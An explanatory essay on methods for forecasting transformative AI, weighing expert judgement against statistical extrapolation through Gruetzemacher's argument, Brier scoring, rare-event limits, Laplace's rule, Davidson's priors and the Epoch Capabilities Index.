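# Relying on Expert Judgement to Forecast AI

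## Two ways to forecast, and the argument for relying on experts

Governments, companies and safety researchers want forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because they have to plan for it. A ministry that expects machines to take over most office work in five years will spend its money differently from one that expects this in fifty. Much of the published forecasting work consists of asking people what they expect. In the oldest survey, from 1972, Donald Michie questioned people at a lecture series at University College London. Researchers ran a dozen more surveys between 2006 and 2019.

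The alternative is to compute a forecast from past data. In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher, then a doctoral researcher at Auburn University, argued that forecasters also need expert judgement to predict the largest changes AI might bring. By "transformative AI" he meant any set of AI technologies that could dramatically reshape social structures or people's quality of life, though other authors set the threshold elsewhere. Many people in the field accept some version of his argument, but it depends on several terms that need to be defined first.

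### Computing a forecast and judging one

Statistical forecasting applies an explicit rule to past data. Suppose a bakery sold 400, 420, 440 and 460 loaves in the last four weeks. The owner's rule is to add the average weekly increase to the latest figure, so she forecasts 480 for next week. Anyone who applies the rule to the same records gets the same number, and she can test the rule on last year's sales before using it to order flour this year.

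Judgmental forecasting draws on what people believe, whether someone asks them informally or by a set procedure. For example, a doctor may have a patient with two rare diseases, when no hospital has records of anyone with both. The family wants to know how long the patient will live. The doctor considers how each disease progresses, past patients who had one or the other, and how frail this patient seems, then answers "about a year". A colleague might have answered "three years". Both may have good reasons, but neither has a rule that a third person could apply to the same facts to get the same answer.

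Many real forecasts combine the two methods. OTexts' *Key principles*, part of an online textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, describes how officials forecast a government's spending on medicines. They calculate consumption per head from departmental records, then multiply it by the forecast population to get monthly volumes and costs. The records don't cover newly subsidised medicines or the effects of new policies, so officials use their judgement to estimate those. They also adjust the calculated figures by hand.

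Shops face the same difficulty with new products. Goodwin (2016) points out that a product has no sales history before it launches, so companies often rely on managers' judgement. However, there may be sales histories for similar products that launched earlier. Forecasters call these a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the event being forecast to help estimate how likely it is. If 30 of 100 comparable launches failed, 30% is a sensible first guess for the chance that the next one will fail.

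A forecast based on comparable past cases depends on which cases are counted as comparable. Goodwin quotes one source that puts the failure rate of new products in American grocery retail at 70 to 80%, and a study by Choffray and Lilien that found 35 to 41%. A manager about to launch a frozen pizza could make very different plans depending on which figure she started from. She can't calculate which past launches resemble hers, so even a forecast that looks like plain arithmetic involves some judgement.

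### Scoring a forecaster

Judgmental forecasts have no rule to inspect, so the natural way to assess them is to check the forecaster's record. One measure of that record is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen.

The usual summary of a record is the Brier score. For each question, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over the questions. Lower is better. Say a forecaster gives 80% to rain on Monday and 30% to rain on Tuesday, and it rains on Monday only:

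- Monday: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Tuesday: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
- Brier score: (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

Someone who answered 50% both times would have scored 0.25. Someone certain of rain on both days would have scored 0 for Monday and 1 for Tuesday, an average of 0.5, which is twice as bad as answering 50%.

The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier worried that forecasters would game the scoring system instead of reporting what they thought, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). She can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p, so she gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating what she believes. Statisticians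 call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and Kolassa describes Brier's as a very common one.

(Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2, and on yes/no questions it is exactly double the version above. The difference matters when comparing scores from different papers.)

Calibration alone is a weak test. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts would not have shown when rain was more likely. She would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecaster, who varied his probabilities, scored 0.19. A good score requires both calibration and the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

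Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. For transformative AI that could take decades, so anyone deciding today whose forecast to trust must rely on forecasters' track records on other questions, or on evidence other than track records.

The word "expert" can refer to either a domain expert or a superforecaster. A domain expert has specialist knowledge of the subject, such as a machine-learning researcher, but may never have made a probabilistic forecast. A superforecaster is a generalist chosen for a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Superforecasting came out of tournaments funded by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, to improve the intelligence community's forecasts, and the questions were typically geopolitical. Gruetzemacher's paper reasonably calls superforecasters "forecasting experts", but many of them have no background in AI.

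### Deep uncertainty

Luck in a card game and the arrival of a new kind of machine are both uncertain, but in different ways. Card games and motor insurance involve ordinary risk, where the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities can be calculated or estimated well. A royal flush in a five-card deal is very rare, but anyone who counts the possible hands can work out that its probability is exactly 1 in 649,740. A motor insurer can't tell which of its drivers will crash this year, but it has a good estimate of how often crashes occur and can set premiums accordingly.

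People face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the possible outcomes. The term comes from researchers who advise on decisions such as long-term planning for a changing climate. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (DMDU) lists what may be missing: a model of how the main forces in a system relate, probability distributions for its key variables, or agreement on how to value the alternative outcomes. The DMDU Society, a professional association, adds that the parties may not agree on which consequences to consider.

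Under deep uncertainty, according to an article that the DMDU Society (2017) reposted, people can list plausible futures and rival descriptions of the system but cannot rank them by likelihood, as they could under risk. Without that ranking, an insurer could not set a premium. The lack of a ranking also undermines the ordinary way of planning, which is to forecast the conditions and then choose the best action for them. Robert Lempert and Miro call this "predict-then-act" in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, a course on a US government climate site, and teach that it works well when uncertainties are small but can break down when they are deep.

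In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to AI. They described putting numbers on the catastrophic risks of very powerful AI systems as a problem of deep uncertainty.

### Gruetzemacher's argument

He does not number his steps, but they come to this:

1. Statistical methods do not suffice for events that are highly uncertain, rare or unprecedented.
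2. Transformative AI is such an event.
3. Judgement can supply what statistics cannot.
4. So forecasting transformative AI requires expert judgement.

Premise 1 comes from the general literature on forecasting. Gruetzemacher cites J. Scott Armstrong's 2001 handbook, *Principles of Forecasting*, and a 2010 review by Paul Goodwin and George Wright of how well forecasting methods anticipate rare events. He presents the premise as an exception, since forecasters prefer statistical methods for most purposes and turn to judgement when there is little or no historical data, when uncertainty is large, or when the system is complex. The conditions in the premise differ in how much historical data is available. Large earthquakes are rare, but seismologists have a long record of them, whereas a machine that matches people at every task would be unprecedented, so there is no record to draw on.

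He gives several grounds for premise 2. There are no past cases of transformative AI, and nobody knows which technical designs would produce it. Human-level AI, one form it might take, has no agreed definition or definitive test, so forecasters can use the term for different events. He also reports contrary evidence from some studies, which found that statistical forecasts of technology were more accurate than other kinds and that computers and autonomous systems were among the most predictable subjects. He contrasts these findings with a 2017 warning from Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell that simply extrapolating past trends would mislead.

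He argues less for premise 3 than for the other two. He writes that where data are missing or the uncertainty is irreducible, judgmental techniques are "commonly the best or only options". Presumably his reason is the same one that makes the doctor's prognosis worth having. A person can reason from how a thing works, draw on partly similar cases and notice that something is different this time, which a formula fitted to old data cannot do. An online AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, makes the point more explicitly. It turns to expert judgement and superforecasters where direct data are limited or no clear reference class exists, on the grounds that people can bring in qualitative insights that pure trend analysis might miss.

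There is also a small gap between premise 3, which concerns judgement in general, and the conclusion, which concerns expert judgement. CeSIA's textbook accepts superforecasters as well as experts. Gruetzemacher is more doubtful about superforecasting, which he describes as a poor fit for seemingly impossible predictions and for questions about existential risk. He also mentions, without endorsing it, a suggestion that only people who work closely on advanced AI may be qualified to forecast it, citing the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. If the suggestion is right, the pool of useful forecasters is very small.

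*Are we trending toward transformative AI*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, reaches much the same conclusion by comparing the problem with forecasting an election. FiveThirtyEight had hundreds of polls and a model of how accurate past polls had been. Karnofsky had no comparably rich data or similar past forecasts to learn from, and he was looking decades ahead instead of months. He concluded that he would have to rely more on "intuition, guesswork and judgment".

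### A strength and a weakness

Gruetzemacher made the argument in defence of his own forecasting framework. It centres on a technique he calls judgmental distillation mapping, in which experts help to build a map of how future technologies depend on one another, with probabilities attached. The technique needs a lot of experts. He counts this reliance among the framework's "greatest strengths", because the problem calls for judgement, but also among its "most obvious weaknesses".

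His reasons for the second description are practical. The method may be hard to apply when access to experts is "limited or biased (as in a single organization)". It also takes a lot of resources, since a skilled team has to break the problem down, write individual questions for each expert and combine the answers. He expects some sceptics to think that the demand for experts makes the method unworkable. He finds that view extreme but calls the number of experts a credible challenge. He says the framework could be revised to rely less on experts, but that it is unclear whether this would improve it.

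Historical data and statistical forecasts are still among the main inputs to Gruetzemacher's method, along with scenarios and earlier judgmental forecasts. An organiser might show an expert a chart that extends an indicator's past trend into the future, and ask whether the extension is reasonable. An expert who disagrees has to explain why and describe a better trend. The organiser can then press further, for example by asking whether the economics could sustain the growth, or by raising another expert's objection. In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2020) concluded that forecasting complex future technologies takes a combination of judgmental, statistical and scenario techniques. The argument is therefore that judgement is necessary, not that it is enough on its own.

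Gruetzemacher's later work with colleagues complicates the 2019 argument. To draw up their research agenda, they ran a Delphi, a procedure in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. The participants rated the importance of forecasting methods from 1 to 5. Hybrid methods, which combine statistics and judgement, averaged 4.52, extrapolation 4.07, and expert elicitation (formal procedures for getting probabilities or quantities out of experts) 3.38. Each figure came from only five or six raters, so the differences are weak evidence. But the participants knew the field, and they seem to have thought extending trend lines was more important than asking people like themselves.

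### Two meanings of "required"

Gruetzemacher summarises the literature by saying that for such problems "judgmental forecasting techniques are required". That can mean that judgement is unavoidable, because somebody needs a forecast and no data will yield one, or that judgement gets the answer right. His phrase "best or only" covers both readings, though a method can be the only option without being a good one.

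If premises 1 and 2 are true, they support the first meaning, because they rule out computing the answer and so leave only the option of asking someone. They don't show how good that person's answer will be. The family of the patient with two rare diseases can only ask the doctor, but that doesn't make the doctor's answer of "about a year" any more likely to be right.

The Brier score, where lower is better, shows how much the two meanings can differ. Imagine ten yes/no questions with no usable data, and an expert who answers 90% to each. Five of the events happen. The expert scores 0.01 on each of those and 0.81 on each of the others, an average of 0.41. Someone who admitted having no idea and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Relying on the expert would have led to a worse score, even though the expert's judgement was the only source of information available.

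Even the first meaning applies only when somebody needs a forecast. A planner who can find a policy that does tolerably well across many futures may not need to know which one is coming. Every forecast also relies on judgement in a weak sense, since someone had to choose the bakery's rule and someone has to pick the reference class for the frozen pizza. Because this is true of all forecasts, it gives no special support to surveying AI researchers about the 2040s.

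The argument therefore depends on premise 3 to show that expert judgement is accurate as well as unavoidable. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook makes the same distinction. Its chapter *Judgmental forecasts* treats judgement as the only feasible approach when there are no data, but warns that it is subjective and has limitations. Its recommended remedies include using checklists, writing down assumptions, and keeping records of forecasts to compare with what happened. *Judgmental adjustments*, from the same book, gives an example of such a comparison. A tourism forecasting committee adjusted its forecasts in group meetings, and a plot of the published forecasts against data up to 2011 showed that they were still too optimistic.

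Gruetzemacher's literature review found no work that had assessed the quality of technology forecasts from Delphi or the other powerful judgmental techniques.

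## Where statistical forecasting breaks down

Gruetzemacher's argument starts from the premise that statistical methods do not suffice for events that are highly uncertain, rare or unprecedented. He bases this partly on *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* (Goodwin and Wright, 2010). The paper examines which methods give well-calibrated probabilities for rare events with large consequences, and lists six causes of poor calibration. Five of them can spoil a forecast computed from data: too few past cases, misleading past cases, the wrong statistical model, mistaken beliefs about causes, and a badly framed question. The sixth, cognitive bias, mainly affects human judgement.

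### Too few past cases, or misleading ones

The more narrowly a forecaster defines an event, the fewer cases its reference class contains. Goodwin and Wright point out that the number of terrorist attacks of all kinds worldwide in a year is easier to predict than the number of terrorist kidnappings in a week. Chance explains much of the difference. If attacks happen independently and a yearly count averages 400, it will typically vary by about 20 either way by chance alone, or 5%. A weekly count that averages 4 will typically vary by about 2, or half the average.

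A forecaster with too few past cases can widen the reference class, but the cases she adds will resemble her event less. Some events have no comparable cases at all. For example, Goodwin and Wright see no past analogies for the Gulf Stream ceasing to flow within twenty years.

Even a long record can mislead if conditions have changed. Suppose a town has measured its river every day for 40 years, but five years ago a developer paved over the hillside upstream. Rain now reaches the river much faster, so the first 35 years of measurements describe a river that behaved differently. The town could use only the last five years, but then it might mistake a short run of wet winters for a lasting change. Goodwin and Wright warn about both errors, and add that the further ahead someone forecasts, the fewer past cases are likely to be relevant.

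The record may also be too short to include the worst events. A flood that comes once in 200 years on average has an 82% chance of being absent from a 40-year record (0.995^40). If it is absent, an analyst who relied only on past frequency would give it a probability of zero.

### When the formula does not fit the extremes

Stock markets produce a new data point every trading day, so analysts have thousands of them. They still have to choose a formula to describe the data, and many financial models use the normal distribution, or bell curve. On Black Monday in October 1987, the American stock market fell by 20 standard deviations in a day (a standard deviation measures the typical size of a daily movement). Goodwin and Wright take that figure from Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk. Taleb calculated that if price changes followed a normal distribution, a fall of that size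 should happen once in "every several billion lifetimes of the universe".

The most likely explanation is that price changes don't follow a normal distribution. A distribution is fat-tailed if extreme values are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. One simple kind is a power law, where doubling the size of an event always makes it rarer by the same factor. The table compares the normal distribution with an illustrative power law in which a fall twice as large happens one-eighth as often. Both columns start from the same frequency for a fall of three standard deviations, about once in three years of trading.

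| One-day fall of at least | Normal distribution | Illustrative fat-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1 day in 741 | 1 day in 741 |
| 6 standard deviations | 1 day in 1 billion | 1 day in 5,900 |
| 12 standard deviations | 1 day in 6 × 10³² | 1 day in 47,000 |
| 20 standard deviations | 1 day in 4 × 10⁸⁸ | 1 day in 220,000 |

Under the fat-tailed assumption, a crash like the one in 1987 should happen about once in 870 years of trading. That is still rare, but an investor could reasonably plan for it.

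The two formulas would be hard to tell apart on ordinary days, which are nearly all days. Goodwin and Wright explain that a model's fit depends mainly on data near the middle of the distribution, because most of the data lie there. A model can therefore match thousands of observations closely and still be very wrong about the few extreme ones that matter most. Analysts also have reason to prefer the normal distribution because it keeps the mathematics simple and lets them use well-established techniques.

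Extreme value theory is statisticians' main answer to this problem. The analyst studies only the extremes and fits a distribution suited to them. She has to estimate the tail index, which determines how thick the distribution's tail is, from the few extremes on record.

She also has to decide what counts as extreme. If she has 10,000 days of prices, the worst 1% gives her 100 observations and the worst 10% gives her 1,000. The larger sample makes her estimate about three times as precise, since random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. But many of the 900 extra days were only mildly bad and may follow a different pattern from crashes. As Goodwin and Wright put it, lowering the threshold makes the estimate more precise but also more biased.

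Small errors in estimating the tail can greatly change the predicted frequency of extreme events. In the table, doubling the size of a fall makes it eight times rarer. If the true factor were six, a crash of 20 standard deviations would come about once in 400 years, and if it were ten, about once in 1,600. If the record contains no falls above a certain size, the analyst can estimate how often larger ones occur only by assuming that the pattern in her data continues.

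### Mistaken causes and the wrong question

Statistical models that forecast one quantity from another can fail because the modeller has misunderstood how the two are linked. Suppose a toy company has advertised on television only in December, and its sales have risen each time. A model fitted to its records would forecast a large jump in sales from a summer campaign, because the modeller has mistaken the effect of Christmas for the effect of advertising.

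Goodwin and Wright note that a correlation may come from a hidden third factor, or may hold only in the conditions under which people collected the data. They add that a plausible theory doesn't rule out either problem, since people often adopt a theory because it fits the same past data. The risk of being misled by a correlation is greatest when forecasting unprecedented events, which often involve new conditions.

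Forecasters can also ask the wrong question. Goodwin and Wright call this frame blindness. People settle on one way of seeing a problem, perhaps because of habit or their profession, and stop asking what it leaves out. A company might forecast its competitors' behaviour accurately and then lose its market to a new industry it had never considered.

A large European bank's mortgage business held a planning exercise only months before the American subprime mortgage crisis. None of the directors mentioned anything that might lead to such a crisis, and the bank was considering taking on more subprime lending. Better statistics on the risks the directors had in mind would not have helped, because someone first had to think of the risk they had missed.

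AI forecasting may have its own frame problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed in 2020 that most earlier forecasts were about machines reaching general human-level intelligence. They wrote that other kinds of advanced AI could also transform society, but that researchers had put little effort into forecasting them. A perfectly calibrated forecast of when human-level AI will arrive would be of limited use to a government if another kind of AI transformed its economy first.

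### Black swans with precedents

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb made the crash of 1987 part of a much broader argument that rare, unforeseeable events with enormous effects shape much of history. On the strongest reading of his view, people cannot usefully forecast such events and should instead prepare so that surprises do them little harm.

Werther (2013), in *Recognizing When Black Swans Aren't*, an essay for the Society of Actuaries, replied that many supposed black swans are large, rare events that people could have seen coming. He accepts that some events are unpredictable with current methods, but thinks the label has become too popular. In a journal article from the same year, *When Black Swans Aren't*, he argued that the strong view does practical damage, because professionals who believe that nobody can forecast large, rare events will not try to get better at it and will have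 an excuse when they miss one.

Some of his evidence is weak. He cites Nate Silver, who correctly forecast the winner of every state in the 2012 US presidential election, and stock analysts who have won the same award six or more times. These people may well be skilled, but elections come at regular intervals with plenty of polls, and analysts can learn from the market every day.

Research on terrorism supports him better. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest attack on record. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard estimated an 11–35% chance that at least one attack of that size would have happened somewhere since 1968, even though the attacks look like a good example of a black swan. They based the estimate on how quickly attacks in a global database become rarer as they become deadlier, and reported that the result held up even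 if they used only data up to 1998.

Seismologists do something similar when they use small earthquakes to estimate the frequency of large ones. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each extra point of magnitude. Seismologists can therefore give a rough probability for a major earthquake in a region that has never recorded one, which engineers can use to decide how strong buildings need to be.

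Both estimates give a frequency but no date, and Clauset and Woodard could not have told anyone to watch for hijacked aircraft. Precedents are also easier to recognise afterwards. Goodwin and Wright remark that the causes of the subprime crisis seem obvious now but don't seem to have been obvious to people in the finance industry beforehand. So anyone who claims that an event had usable precedents should show that a forecaster could have identified them in advance, as Clauset and Woodard tried to do by ending their data in 1998.

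Still, these examples count against the part of Gruetzemacher's premise about rare events. Statisticians can often forecast rare events if smaller events of the same kind are common and they understand how frequency changes with size. But it is much less clear what the smaller versions of transformative AI would be.

### An event that has never happened

Some unprecedented events are easy to forecast. The world's population has never reached 10 billion, but Cold Takes points out that anyone can estimate when it will by extending the existing trend. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how, in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended a chart of chess programs' ratings and correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in a match for the first time in 1997. Both events were new, but each consisted of a measured quantity with a long history passing a certain level.

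Without such a measure, the forecaster may know only that the event has not happened yet. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to make a forecast from that alone. He imagined someone who knew only that the sun had risen every day so far, and asked how likely it was to rise tomorrow.

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that an event has the same chance of happening in every trial, such as every day or every year. The forecaster does not know that chance, so she starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates after each trial. This is equivalent to adding two extra trials to her data, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. After n years without the event, she therefore counts one occurrence in n + 2 trials and estimates the probability of the event next year as 1/(n + 2).

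To look further ahead, she multiplies the chances that it fails to happen in each year:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Nearly everything cancels. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that the event happens at least once in the next m years:

**m/(n + m + 1)**

Historians usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2026, that makes 70 years without success, and the probability of success in the next ten years is 10/(70 + 10 + 1), or 12%. But a forecaster could reasonably date the first serious attempts to 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests by wide margins. That leaves only 14 years without success, and the probability becomes 10/(14 + 10 + 1), or 40%. Two forecasters who agree about everything that has happened in AI can therefore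 reach very different probabilities just by starting their counts in different years.

The rule's forecast also depends on how long a trial is assumed to last, a choice that shouldn't affect anyone's expectations about AI. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calculated what the rule would have implied at the start of AI research. One trial a year gives a 91% chance of success within the first ten years, one every two years gives 83%, and one a month gives 99%.

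The third choice is the prior, meaning the forecaster's beliefs before seeing any evidence. Laplace's prior implies a 50% chance of building human-level AI in the first year of trying. As Davidson says, ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly, and a forecaster who starts far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after decades of failure.

Laplace's rule produces a probability from very few facts, but the forecaster has to choose the start date, the unit of trial and the prior. Here, these judgements largely determine the answer.

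### A more careful version

Davidson kept Laplace's basic idea but tried to make the choices defensible. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956, learning only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not yet arrived.

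His main change was to lower the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year. If this probability is 1/N and the forecaster otherwise follows Laplace, the probability of success in the next m years is m/(N + n + m − 1). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's original rule. The table applies the formula to the ten years after 2026.

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
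|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If the first-trial probability is low, the start date hardly matters, because a forecaster who always expected AGI to be difficult is not very surprised by either 14 or 70 years of failure. But she then needs a good estimate of how difficult AGI seemed at the start, and Davidson found that this input affected his results more than any other.

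He looked for it in four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He listed 11 successes in science and technology, with a median completion time of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the failures, he made an allowance for that. His conservative estimate was 1/300 and his optimistic one 1/50.
- **Technologies that transform work and society.** Assuming that there had been two such developments in history, he got an upper limit of 1/130. He admitted that there may be no past examples with an impact comparable to AGI's.
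- **Other transformative technologies that researchers are now trying to build.** If each had a high chance of success, the world should expect an implausible number of them in the next decade. This suggested an upper limit of 1/100.
- **Famous unsolved problems in mathematics.** Researchers solve about one in 170 of them each year.

The mathematical problems had the best data, but Davidson thought they were the least informative, because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. He considered the ambitious technologies the most relevant, although his evidence for them was a short list he had compiled himself. He called all four arguments "fairly weak" and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

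He then tried three kinds of trial. When he used calendar years as trials, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4%. The estimate rose to 8% when he used growth in the total work done by AI researchers, and to 15% when he used growth in the computing power used to develop AI. He expected both to grow quickly, so each year would contain more trials. To combine the results, he used intuition to choose starting weights of 30% for each kind of trial and 10% for AGI being impossible.

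His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, though he thought reasonable choices could give anything from 1% to 18%. He described the judgements involved as "highly subjective" and said that other people using the method would get different results.

A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explainer of Davidson's report, found part of the model reasonable at its level of abstraction but called the first-trial probability "useless", arguing that there is no clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that a forecaster can use the trials as a convenient way to spread her uncertainty over how much effort AGI will take, without believing that success each year is literally random. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a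 few decades their yearly probabilities came within a factor of two of those of his main model. These arguments answer the objection to the trials better than the objection to the first-trial probability, which still comes from reference classes he considered weak.

Davidson found that decades of failure to build AGI could not alone justify a probability much below 5% that it will arrive by 2036, though many people might take them as strong evidence that it is far off. Anyone who gives a much lower probability must have expected, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

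Davidson's method leaves out evidence about how close researchers have come. It would give the same probability in two worlds that had put the same effort into AI since 1956, even if AI systems could do nearly every human task in one and almost none in the other. Davidson intended the method as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence.

That missing evidence may explain some of the gap between Davidson's results and other forecasts. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reviewed several forecasts and rated his the best of those based on broad comparisons with past cases. Its median date was after 2100. The judgement-based forecast they rated highest, from a group of forecasters called Samotsvety, had a median of 2043. A planner would act very differently on the two dates, but the comparison doesn't show which forecast is right.

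### "Unreliable" and "may outperform"

Goodwin and Wright summarised their review in a table that sets eight methods against the six causes of poor calibration. These are their verdicts on statistical forecasting and on expert judgement without any special procedure:

| Cause of poor calibration | Statistical forecasting | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Few past cases | Unreliable | May outperform statistical methods |
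| Unsuitable past cases | Unreliable | Experts may focus on present circumstances and miss the wider picture |
| Wrong statistical model | Unreliable | Not applicable |
| Mistaken causes | The model may contain false assumptions | Experts may defend a pet theory |
| Cognitive biases | Avoids them in handling the data, but they may affect the choice of data and method | Experts are likely to suffer from them |
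| A frame nobody questions | Does not address it | An expert from one school of thought is unlikely to address it |

The first row is the most important for Gruetzemacher's argument, and it supports his claim that statistical methods struggle when data are scarce. But he cites the review for the stronger claim that such problems require judgement, whereas Goodwin and Wright say only that experts "may outperform" statistics. Experts could outperform an unreliable method and still be unreliable. Goodwin and Wright use the same cautious phrase for prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and for judgements that experts make by breaking a problem into parts.

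The rest of the expert column is not much more encouraging. An expert who doesn't use a statistical model can't choose the wrong one, but she can still learn from misleading cases, believe a false theory or answer the wrong question. In their text, Goodwin and Wright go further and call the common-sense assumption that experts can judge the likelihood of rare, high-impact events "ill-founded", mainly because such events give experts so little feedback.

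## How far extrapolating trends works for AI

Gruetzemacher's second premise, that transformative AI is an event statistics cannot handle, can be challenged. AI may follow a steady, measurable trend, as world population does. If it does, and someone can say which point on that trend counts as transformative, a forecaster could extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach that point, with little need for experts.

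### The record of past technology forecasts

Gruetzemacher himself cited research that favours trend lines. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked about 300 old forecasts from a project for the US Department of Defense against what later happened. They tested whether accuracy depended on any of nine attributes, such as the forecasting method or the type of technology.

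Only the method and the length of the forecast made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods beat qualitative ones, and short forecasts beat long ones. However, more of the events that experts predicted eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. For example, an engineer who said in 1960 that people would carry telephones in their pockets by 1975 would have been right about the technology but decades too early. This distinction matters for transformative AI because much of the argument is about when it will arrive.

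The same team then enlarged its sample to 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, of which it could verify 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts from numerical trends again had the highest success rates. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than those about other technologies, as they had in the smaller study, but the reason isn't clear from either dataset.

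Steady trends are one possible reason. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed as likely in 1967. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication proved right, compared with fewer than half in other fields, and Albright attributed the difference to sustained trends in the underlying technology. Kahn and Wiener mostly used judgement and scenarios, so this result is stronger evidence for the predictability of computing than for the claim that formulas forecast better than people.

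Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, looked only at forecasts of ten years or more, and included subjects such as population and energy. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would therefore succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. These are her results for the five most common methods:

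| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert sourcing | 10 of 61 | 16% |

The experts' record looks terrible, but nearly all their forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. Some were so vague that it is hard to say what would have made them true. One was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Another was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, though they had already carried bazookas since 1942.

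The quantitative forecasts came from three documents. In a NASA report on space, 68% were right, compared with 43% in a United Nations report on urban and rural population and 20% in a report on agriculture. Because accuracy varied this much within one method, differences in subject and document probably explain some of the gap between methods too.

Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study but found it hard to learn from. Its essay *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that the forecasts differed in difficulty and that most such exercises offer no simple baseline for comparison. Mullins and Fye and colleagues both tested their forecasts against "random guesses", which the essay rejects as unconvincing. Because nobody assigned methods to questions at random, it is also hard to tell what caused the differences in accuracy.

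People tend to extrapolate trends when they have a good series of data, and a quantity with a good series is often easier to predict by any method. The studies therefore give a reason to use trend lines for AI wherever a long, steady series exists, but they provide much less evidence about how well trend lines would work on questions without one.

### Nine months of the Epoch Capabilities Index

AI researchers measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark makes a poor trend line because no system can score above 100%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. (Language models did most of the drafting of this RAND report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

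The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling by putting results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI assumes that each AI model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI then finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores at once. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one 160, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 95% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A successor at 165 should score 99% and 62%, a gain of only 4 points on the easy benchmark but 35 on the hard one. The index can therefore keep rising as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks.

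The Epoch Capabilities Index uses arbitrary units. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. By December 2025 the best score was 154.7. Using data up to that month, Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score was growing by about 15 points a year.

Extending the trend of 15 points a year by about 0.73 years, to early September 2026, gives a projected best score of 154.7 + 0.73 × 15, or about 165.6. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that month, and Epoch AI scored it at 167.

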